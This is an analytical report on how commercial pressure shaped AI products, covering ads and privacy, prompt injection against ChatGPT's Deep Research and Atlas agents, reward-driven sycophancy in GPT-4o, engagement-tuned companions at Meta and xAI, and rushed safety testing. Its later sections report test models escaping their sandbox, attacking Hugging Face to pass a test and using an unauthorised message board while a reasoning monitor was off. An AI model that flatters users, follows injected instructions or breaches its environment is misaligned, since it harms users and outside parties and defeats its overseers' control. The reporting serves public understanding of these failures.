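Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds* quotes OpenAI's privacy policy, which stated in June 2025 that the company did not process personal data for targeted advertising. OpenAI announced its advertising trial the following January (Willison, 2026).

By April 30, 2026, OpenAI had a new policy that described a working advertising business. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI now receives data from advertisers about what people buy, and that it had an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year. OpenAI also shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners. The Keyword reports that marketing cookies are on by default for free users, who can switch them off, and that Plus and Enterprise subscribers do not get them.

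OpenAI had promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell users' data, in a statement that Campaign Asia's *OpenAI announces plans for ads in ChatGPT* reprinted. The April policy doesn't obviously break that promise. OpenAI receives purchase records and sends out identifiers, but it says it does not share conversations with its marketing partners. The promise is narrower than it may sound, because OpenAI could still place a mattress advertisement beside a conversation about back pain without letting the advertiser read the conversation.

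Nobody disputes that OpenAI ran its advertising trial for money. The company says advertisements pay for free and cheap access, which is a real benefit to people who can't afford a subscription. It reported in March 2026 that the trial had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed the advertisements. But OpenAI chose those measures itself, and people may rarely dismiss the advertisements only because they have learned to ignore them, as they do elsewhere on the internet.

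The timing of the advertisements is a point in OpenAI's favour. They arrived after months of delay, according to another report by PPC Land (2026), and in December 2025 the company had declared a "code red" that directed its resources towards improving its product. OpenAI evidently didn't take the advertising money as soon as it could, perhaps because it judged that losing users to a rival would cost more.

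### When stored data gets out

Conversations can leak in more ways the longer a company keeps them and the more systems it copies them into. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from users who had not opted out of training. The links were unlisted, and OpenAI had most of the images taken down.

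*OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data". According to the article, OpenAI removes account details before training and filters out names and contact details, and it said it could not link the images back to accounts. That protects users to some extent, although a photograph can identify someone without a name attached. It also means OpenAI may be unable to tell the people affected.

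The leak was a mistake and involved 53 images, a tiny number for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The default settings determined who was at risk. Consumers who had never opened the settings were exposed, while business customers' files were kept out of the training data unless an administrator had chosen otherwise.

Some risks of storing chats come from outside the company. *Position* describes a federal court order of May 2025 that required OpenAI to preserve consumers' chats even after the users had deleted them. OpenAI gained nothing from that order. A court can only order a company to preserve conversations it holds, so keeping less data would protect users' chats from lawsuits as well as from hackers.

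### Automating privacy reviews at Meta

NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews that assess new features for privacy risks, harm to young people and the spread of dangerous content before release. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions, would automate only low-risk ones, and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. According to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

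The plan openly aims for speed, so this was deliberate. It is less clear whether this harms users. A reviewer with 200 routine changes to check may miss the one that matters, and automation could free that person's time. The questionnaire is the weak point because the team that answers it wants to launch, and product managers in the interview studies said that launches earn promotions.

One experiment offers some support for using AI to assess privacy risks. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVY*, asked 24 people who build AI products but are not privacy experts to assess the privacy risks of a product idea, some with a written template and others with suggestions from a language model. Thirteen independent privacy experts judged that the people with the language model identified more relevant and more serious risks and proposed better ways to reduce them.

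In that experiment the model made suggestions and a person decided, whereas Meta's plan leaves many decisions to the system. The participants also had no launch date to meet. The results make it hard to argue that every use of AI in privacy reviews is careless, but they don't show that automatic approval is as good as human approval. Meta could test this by sending a random sample of automatically approved features to human reviewers and publishing how many serious risks they find.

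### Browsers and agents that strangers can mislead

The opening section described an email assistant that a stranger could trick, and the security company Radware found a real example. Instructions hidden in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent pass on data from a user's Gmail account without the user clicking on anything. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI repaired the flaw after Radware disclosed it. The entry describes potential harm and names no victims. It also doesn't suggest that OpenAI knew of the flaw beforehand, so this looks like a mistake.

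Specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, is a different case because the company knew about the problem. In Atlas's agent mode, the model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. In launch week, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Fortune (2025) reported that users were already posting examples of successful attacks.

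Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) stated that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that agent mode gives attackers more to target. Brave had already warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable (Fortune, 2025). That warning deserves some suspicion because Brave makes a competing browser, but OpenAI largely agreed with it.

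OpenAI knew of the weakness, so Atlas meets the first condition for the charge of knowingly releasing a risky product. The company could presumably have waited, but no public evidence shows that it went ahead for financial reasons. It also has a reasonable defense: if nobody can ever solve the problem completely, waiting for a solution means never releasing an agent, and people still use email despite fraud. OpenAI also supplied protections, including confirmation requests before the agent sends an email or buys something, and a mode that works without the user's accounts.

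It is harder to judge how much testing was enough. After launching Atlas, OpenAI trained a model to attack the browser's agent. The model tried each attack in a simulator and used the agent's response to improve the attack. In one demonstration, a user asked for an automatic out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The model found methods of attack that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had revealed. In December, the company gave all Atlas users a version of the agent trained to resist them.

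AI companies often argue that early release exposes faults that no laboratory would find. This episode supports that argument only in part. Outsiders found weaknesses within days, and OpenAI uses attacks seen in real use to improve its defences. But OpenAI found the new attacks in a simulator, without needing any customers. It might have found them before October if it had put the same effort into the search earlier, although the tool may not have been ready by then.

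Users probably did not knowingly accept the risk. OpenAI advises them to stay logged out where they can and to avoid broad requests, such as dealing with all their email. The advice is sensible, but users who follow it give up much of what makes an agent attractive. Like the buyers in Anderson's account of software security, they also can't judge the size of the remaining risk, because OpenAI did not publish how often attacks still succeed.

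Demonstrations of this kind show that an attack can work but give little evidence of how often it does. Even an attack that rarely works could matter, because hostile messages cost almost nothing to send. An attack that works on one agent in 10,000 would succeed 1,000 times if a criminal reached ten million agents.

### Software written in a hurry

Companies also use AI to write the code for their own products faster. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, collected signs that quality was suffering. The examples concern reliability more than security, and Orosz picked them because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how common such faults are.

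One fault was on the front page of Claude's website, where customers who began typing before the page finished loading lost their first words. Anthropic, which writes about 80% of its code with its own AI, fixed this three days after Orosz complained in public. Orosz thinks releasing rough products makes business sense for Anthropic, which built its Cowork assistant in ten days, while Microsoft needed two to three months to respond. Customers probably gain from the policy too when a fault is this minor, because they lost only a few words and got new features months sooner.

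An internal Amazon note about a series of failures in the company's online shop listed new uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the causes. In a separate incident, one customer-facing service at its cloud division went down for 13 hours after engineers let an AI coding tool make changes and the tool deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on. Amazon then told junior and mid-level engineers in its retail business to get a senior colleague's approval for changes made with AI.

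The note shows that Amazon's staff were using the tools before the company had settled how to use them safely, but not that anyone had weighed the danger and gone ahead for profit. Amazon accepted slower work once it saw the damage, and had good reason to, since its online shop can't sell anything while it is down. A company whose chatbot keeps intimate conversations for years gets no such early warning, because a leak first harms the people who wrote them.

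## Documented cases of chatbots tuned for engagement

Internal documents and employees' accounts partly explain how OpenAI, Meta and xAI (the maker of Grok) came to release chatbots that could harm their users. The most complete record is of a version of ChatGPT that lasted only a few days.

### How ChatGPT became more flattering

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' anger and doubts. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

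OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in training. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines weighted reward signals for such things as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer.

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

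Suppose, for example, using invented numbers, that a frank answer about the cereal café scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Score of the frank answer | Score of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

With 20% of the weight on what users like, training still favours the frank answer, but with 40% it favours flattery. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards what users like would look harmless when tested separately but would together reverse the result. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial on its own.

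The combined version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured much the same approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to win.

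Some of the OpenAI employees who try out each new model said that the update "felt" slightly off. Their impressions were the company's only grounds for holding it back, and it released the update because users had responded positively. A week later, OpenAI described that decision as "the wrong call".

### How clear the warnings were

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They agree with OpenAI about the order of events but describe a clearer warning and a more commercial motive than OpenAI does.

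| | OpenAI's account | The Times investigation |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users liked the new version | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| Employees' concerns | Tone and style felt wrong; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The model was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations; staff opened a Slack channel about sycophancy |
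| Reason for the launch | Positive signals from users | Performance metrics outweighed staff impressions, at a company that needed more people to use and pay for ChatGPT |
| Version restored afterwards | An earlier one with "more balanced responses" | One from late March that was also too sycophantic |

OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy is hard to reconcile with the existence of a Slack channel about it, though both could be true if the channel was separate from the formal testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the channel before they describe the launch, but they don't give its date. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Fortune pointed out that the company's written rules for the model already forbade flattery, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

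The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* retells the warning in stronger terms, stating that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned against the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report only that the team said the model felt off, which is a reason to investigate further but not a recommendation to stop the release.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, also provides evidence of an earlier warning. According to passages in ziyunli's notes on the article, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on them because GPT-4o was so popular, although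 early versions trained this way had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

The evidence about motive is weaker. By April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Times that people return because they find the product useful, which is surely true of many of them. Neither account describes anyone arguing for the launch because it would bring in more money. According to The Decoder, the technology executive Mikhail Parakhin gave a different explanation, saying developers made ChatGPT flattering because users couldn't bear frank descriptions of themselves. He added that maintaining a separate, more direct model would be "too expensive", so cost may still have played some part.

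OpenAI could easily have delayed the update, since it already had a working model in service. It's less clear who could have ordered a delay. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but OpenAI says only that "we" made the decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, includes among its unanswered questions how the release was approved and who was accountable for it.

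In this episode, OpenAI seems to have missed a harm because it had put more effort into measuring approval than into detecting harm. The new version was also bad for business because OpenAI's most vocal users hated it, so the metrics were a poor guide to the company's interests as well as its users'.

### The version that stayed

OpenAI's choice of a replacement probably affected people more than the update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company restored the March version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI therefore had good reason to know that the replacement had the same fault to some degree. Keeping it was partly a real trade-off, since users also benefit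 from better answers about mathematics.

Signs of trouble appeared before April. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger had tested an earlier OpenAI model around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

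The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists' examples can't show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain cases that developed over weeks or months.

Nobody measured the harm at the time. OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. After August 2025, the company analysed a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With so many users, some would be ill whatever the chatbot did, so to estimate its effect, OpenAI would need comparable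 figures from before the sycophantic versions, or from similar people who didn't use them.

### Growth targets after the rollback

OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification.

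OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, released that August, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack messages. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be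 friendlier again. Users could choose its personality.

The memo is the best evidence that OpenAI had an explicit engagement target while it was deciding how warm its chatbot should be. It doesn't show that anyone weakened a safeguard to meet the target. A model can be warmer without encouraging delusions. Choosing a friendly tone is also a more deliberate choice for a user than rating a response by clicking a thumb icon.

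During the "code red" of December 2025, Altman told OpenAI teams to rely more on one-click feedback from everyday users, according to The Mainstream. OpenAI already knew that such feedback could produce flattery. It also had plans to test for flattery before launch, so the risk depended on whether a poor result could actually stop the release of a popular model.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, summarising an investigation by The Information, reports signs that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the later stages of training. It links this to ChatGPT's tendency to offer several follow-up suggestions. Some employees objected to this "engagement farming". The account is second-hand, and follow-up suggestions can be useful, but it describes the same problem as April's, with a measure of use affecting how engineers train the model.

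In 2026 OpenAI also moved in the other direction by reducing "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*. Users had complained, and some had joined a movement to quit ChatGPT, so the change may also have helped growth. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention that June. Those records may eventually clarify how the company made these choices.

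### Meta's rules for conversations with children

In August 2025, Reuters revealed the contents of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide which behaviour to accept when they built and trained the company's chatbots. *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), Dawn's reprint of the Reuters report, describes rules that allowed romantic or "sensual" conversations with children but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

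Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were erroneous and contradicted company policy. Reviewers in three departments might have missed a few bad examples in 200 pages, but they are less likely to have all overlooked a rule about children and romance. The rulebook stated that its standards were not necessarily ideal or preferred behaviour. It shows what Meta was prepared to tolerate, but not how often children had such conversations or whether Meta wanted them to.

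Emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit give better evidence of who knew about the risks. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) describes objections from January 2024, around the time Meta released its companion chatbots. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic companions portrayed as under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block such companions. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

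According to the documents, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, supported some restrictions on the chatbots and opposed others. One employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. A meeting summary from February 2024 records that he wanted fewer restrictions than staff had proposed, based on "general principles of choice and non-censorship". In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. One of them said staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the AI team's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

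None of the documents cited in the filing is a message or memo by Zuckerberg. The state chose which ones to show, and Stone accused it of cherry-picking. But several senior people evidently saw the danger early, and employees believed that Zuckerberg had the final say. Senator Edward Markey had also written to Zuckerberg in September 2023 to warn him about Meta's AI chatbots.

The documents contain much less evidence about profit. The meeting summary mentions choice and censorship, but not time spent or revenue. Zuckerberg may have believed that adults should be free to have racier conversations, but that doesn't explain refusing parents an off switch, which would have given families more choice without restricting adults. A wish to keep teenagers using the product would explain the refusal, but so might a desire to launch quickly. No document in the report mentions an engagement target for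 the companions.

*Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that a professor at the trial cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time. The tests measured the chatbots' behaviour, not harm to children. Testers often choose requests that are likely to cause failures, so teenagers might see far fewer failures in ordinary use. A high failure rate is also much worse if the company then releases the version that failed.

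In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version. It could have withheld the companions from teenagers two years earlier, while it resolved its own safety staff's objections.

### xAI's jealous companion

De Freitas and colleagues could not determine from their audit of companion apps whether companies had intended their chatbots to pressure users into staying. xAI's instructions to its chatbots show that it did intend this. In the Washington Post article *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, spent much of his time at the company from the spring of 2025. Two people told them that Musk championed a new metric, "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent talking to Grok.

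A chatbot scores higher on total time spent when it takes longer to help. A user who argues with it for 40 minutes and leaves without an answer adds 40 times as much to the total as one who gets a correct answer in one minute.

Weeks after Musk's arrival, xAI released Ani, an anime-style romantic companion. The reporters obtained and verified instructions from Grok's website that told Ani to be possessive and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". Another companion's instructions called for a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now". 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* also found Ani's instructions exposed on the site.

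These instructions prove that xAI meant to hold people's attention, but not that it succeeded or that anyone was worse off. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, needy messages made people more inclined to quit. Some adults may enjoy a jealous character as they would a melodrama. People who are already isolated might respond very differently, and there is no public evidence that xAI checked whether they do.

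The evidence of harm is much stronger for Grok's image tools. Two of the reporters' sources said that safety staff at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people. In December, xAI nevertheless built its image editor into X, where anyone with an account could use it.

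The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. Most of the harm fell on the people in the pictures, who had not chosen to use Grok, so the case involves an externality as well as a failure to protect users.

Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher between January 1 and 19, 2026, than on the same days in December. The image tools may not explain all of the increase, because the scandal brought Grok a lot of publicity and xAI had also released a new model. But the company suffered no loss of popularity during the scandal that would have punished it for ignoring its staff. X later blocked images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images were illegal, and xAI began hiring more safety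 staff.

Much less internal evidence has been made public about Character.AI, which lets people talk to historical and invented characters. Kalley Huang and Paris Martineau of The Information saw messages from September 2024 in which its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, blamed a slowdown in growth partly on the start of the school year. Employees were already worried about the effect on children. Managers clearly knew that many users were young, but the messages contain no instruction to keep them talking. Such an instruction would most directly support the Kentucky Attorney General's allegation that the company put engagement before children's wellbeing.

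## Documents and testimony on shortened safety testing

Since 2024, OpenAI employees, most of them speaking anonymously, have repeatedly told journalists that the company rushed its safety testing to meet launch dates. In 2026, journalists also read internal emails on the subject, and OpenAI published its own account of a serious failure during testing.

| Date | Episode | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
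| May 2024 | OpenAI tests GPT-4o in about a week | Anonymous testimony, which OpenAI partly confirmed |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 over staff objections | Anonymous testimony, with one source on the motive |
| April 2025 | Testing time falls from months to days | Anonymous testimony |
| December 2025 | OpenAI declares a "code red" | Named testimony from its research chief |
| Months before July 2026 | Two employees warn executives about poorly monitored tests | Emails that journalists read, and anonymous testimony about what followed |
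| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into another company's systems | OpenAI's published account |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic delay or cancel work | The companies' public statements |

### Nine days to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, about a year before the update that made it flatter its users. The launch was the first big trial of the company's new procedure for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. In a Washington Post report, three anonymous people described pressure to hurry through the tests. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

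A representative of the testing team, also anonymous, gave the Post a more favourable account. The representative said the timing was "squeezed", but a single week was enough to complete the tests. In April the representative had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could have changed which model OpenAI released, even with the date fixed, but the plan did not protect against problems that take longer than a week to find.

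Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) report in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that testing lasted nine days and that staff worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date could not change. The reporters' sources said OpenAI chose May 13 because Google was due to present new AI features the next day.

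OpenAI's safety team had not completely finished or verified its tests when GPT-4o launched, though its preliminary view was that the model was safe. A researcher later found that the model might exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI replied that those later tests used a flawed method.

OpenAI also said that only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That is hard to reconcile with its representative's account of squeezing the tests in before a launch. Its spokeswoman told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

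Critics and the testing team both say that the launch date limited the testing of GPT-4o, which is good evidence that it did. There is much weaker evidence that this put anyone in danger. Employees expected the model to pass, and the accounts describe no catastrophe after its release, but that would also be the case if the company had taken a bad risk and been lucky.

### From o1 to the "code red"

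OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. One anonymous source told Kahn and colleagues that Sam Altman had pushed for a launch almost as soon as training ended. The company was trying to raise as much as $7 billion, and the source said Altman wanted to convince potential investors that it was still ahead. Many of Murati's teams objected that o1 wasn't ready, but OpenAI released it anyway. After the launch, engineers were still making the model's answers more helpful and safer, work they normally finish before a release.

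This is the most direct claim in these accounts that money decided a release, but it comes from one person. Some staff also objected that o1 was too inconsistent as well as not safe enough, and releasing an inconsistent product is less serious than releasing a dangerous one. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sat on the safety committee of OpenAI's board, replied that the release demonstrated "rigorous evaluations". They may have known more about the tests than the source did, but they were also defending a process they were responsible for overseeing.

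In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This is a reasonable answer for some tests, since a computer can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight. It is less convincing for tests in which an expert tries to get a model to do something dangerous, because the expert needs time to learn from each failed attempt. To judge the reply, outsiders would need to know which tests OpenAI had shortened or dropped, not just how many days the testing took.

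OpenAI declared its "code red" that December, two weeks after Google released a widely praised model. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before. During one, he said, leaders tell employees to drop lower-priority tasks and focus on one goal. Chen spoke on the record and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so his account is reliable evidence that OpenAI sometimes redirects its staff abruptly. He did not say that employees dropped safety tests.

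### Two employees' emails

The strongest evidence about hurried testing comes from 2026. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to a New York Times report in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures. A few months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environment.

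These emails are better evidence than an anonymous person's memory of a meeting because journalists read them. The executives' answer shows that they heard the concern and gave the release schedule as a reason for going ahead. But the public has not seen the full emails, so it is hard to tell how specific the warning was or whether the executives gave other reasons too. The executives may also have wanted to release on time for reasons other than revenue.

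Other people described a wider problem to the Times. A Chinese summary of its report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), says that staff had complained about monitoring for months and felt that the company either ignored them or acted too slowly. Patrick Wardle, an outside security researcher, said that his team had found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history to someone who had already compromised the user's device. The team reported the flaw through the official channel but got no response until Wardle contacted friends at OpenAI. The company then fixed it and paid a $500 reward. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all such reports seriously but needed to improve faster.

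Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been warning leaders about security since before ChatGPT came out. The Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), adds that some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, also wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", though he was commenting on the industry and did not describe a particular decision. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security. A person familiar with the matter said that in August a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

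### What staff saw before the breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Some of the models got out of their closed testing environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did this while looking for ways to pass the test, without direction from any person. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found.

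The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled July's outage did not know about the message board |
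| June 27 | A security alert, which they traced to agents trying to move through the network | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 4 to 8 | Agents had overloaded a shared service until it failed | Staff repaired and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| July 11 to 13 | Nothing that made them stop, while agents broke into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| July 19 to 21 | A new alert about unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and announced it |

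OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. Its account does not mention the two employees' emails, but it describes the kind of monitoring gap that had worried them. The company had software that checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

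OpenAI may have left the monitoring software off because it was in a hurry. It may also have wanted to save money, since it estimates that monitoring increases the computing needed by roughly 20%. OpenAI's own explanation is that it had concentrated its monitoring on training and on its staff's use of new models, which it considered riskier. If that is the reason, OpenAI misjudged the danger rather than knowingly trading safety for speed. All three reasons could be true, and people in a hurry are more likely to misjudge a danger.

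OpenAI's technical report can't settle whether commercial pressure played a part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. A message from the staff on call on June 27 would help a great deal. The case for commercial pressure would be much stronger if they wrote that stopping would delay a launch than if they wrote that the agents looked harmless.

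Also, the model most responsible for the breach was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Executives' wish to release other models on time may have determined how fast the whole company worked, but it doesn't directly explain why this test went wrong.

OpenAI said the breach did not affect its customer data. Much of the damage fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test. The safety testing itself therefore harmed an outside party, a possibility that none of the race models in the economic literature includes.

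### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic revealed in late July that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, according to the Inquirer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that the models had not escaped, because they had internet access by accident. By September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents, and it judged in its own assessment that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests.

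An accidental internet connection is not in itself evidence of commercial pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI also each wrote the account of their own mistakes, and neither had much reason to emphasize deadlines.

Several companies had similar failures within a few months, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's managers were the only problem. The models may have become better at breaking into systems than any of the companies expected. Competition could also be a cause, since all four companies face it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the Times that OpenAI's security seemed particularly bad but that the other companies were not much better.

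*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a newer worry. In November, more than two dozen anonymous sources said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released, and that some feared executives would choose profit over safety. These employees know the models well, so their opinion of the danger deserves attention. Their fear about the executives is a prediction, though, and so far the companies have not released the models.

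### When companies waited

After the breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement in August. The company wrote that its new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

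The breach was only part of the reason. OpenAI had also found signs that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing in that situation. The pause was expensive, so it is better evidence of the company's priorities than the commitment alone. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

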